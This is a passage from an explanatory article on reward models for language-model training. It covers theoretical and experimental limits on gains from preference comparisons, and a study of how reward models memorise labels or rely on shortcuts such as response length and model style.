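The formula combines two limits. The term with K comes from the fact that a language model that stays close to the original can't gain much, however good the labels are. The other term depends on how many responses the labels cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so the best available choice is the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution grows only as √(2 ln n).

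With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, for example, the second term is ln 601, or 6.4, so the gain can't exceed about 3.6 standard deviations. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit by only 5%. Moving the language model beyond K = 6.4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,600 responses, can't raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues recommend that K should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because further optimisation risks harm with no prospect of benefit.

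They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of labellers. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. For the smallest of these models, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest quality reached, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The pattern was similar when about a third of the labels were wrong.

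The experiment strongly supports diminishing returns, but not the exact formula. A curve based on ln M without the square root fitted almost as well, at 99.0%. The theory also assumes that each label gives information only about the responses it compares, whereas the experiment used new prompts and so relied on the reward model's ability to generalise. The "true" quality scores also came from a reward model, which may be easier to imitate than human judgment.

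### Shortcuts that fail on new preferences

Whether a reward model generalises depends on what it has learned from its labels. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) tried to separate general rules from memorised choices. They trained the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of the labellers, so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and left out five times. They then compared the average probability the model gave to the labeller's choice when it had trained on the pair and when it hadn't. If the average is 95% with the pair and 40% without it, the model has memorised that choice without learning a rule that predicts it.

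The study used two datasets of conversations with chatbots, PRISM and Community. In PRISM, the responses came from 21 language models, and the reward model was influenced most by which of them had written each response. It had learned to recognise the style of the language models that people usually preferred, and had to memorise the cases in which a labeller chose a response from a less popular one. In Community, one language model wrote all the responses in each comparison. On that dataset, the reward model did much worse on new pairs from labellers with less education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment.

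On new pairs, the reward models also relied too much on simple features. They tended to favour responses that were longer or more complex, or that did what the user asked, and they had to memorise pairs in which the labeller preferred a short answer or a refusal.

A reward model can predict votes between different language models well by recognising which one wrote each response. This shortcut is useless in reinforcement learning, where a single language model writes every response, so a reward model that relies on it can score well on a benchmark such as PPE's human votes but be of little use for training. In PRISM, such a reward model performed worse when both responses came from the same language model.

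Verhoeven and colleagues also conclude that reward models memorise the wrong pairs: easy ones on which the labeller had a strong preference, rather than subtle ones. This is less convincing for the PRISM models, because their training loss used the strength of each preference. That widens the score gap on strongly preferred pairs, which can look like memorisation. The Community models had no direct access to preference strength and showed a similar pattern, so the loss can't be the whole explanation. The main experiments used a language model with only 1 billion parameters, but a reduced version of the experiments with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

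Some shortcuts seem fixable. The hardest pairs in RM-Bench contain a plain correct answer and a wrong one with more detail and formatting. *Patterning in Practice* lists an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters at 88.9% on the easy pairs, where style favours the correct answer, and 42.1% on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The newer 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40 million pairs scores 97.6% and 93.5%. To check for other shortcuts, Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on groups of labellers, or on language models, that were absent from the training data.
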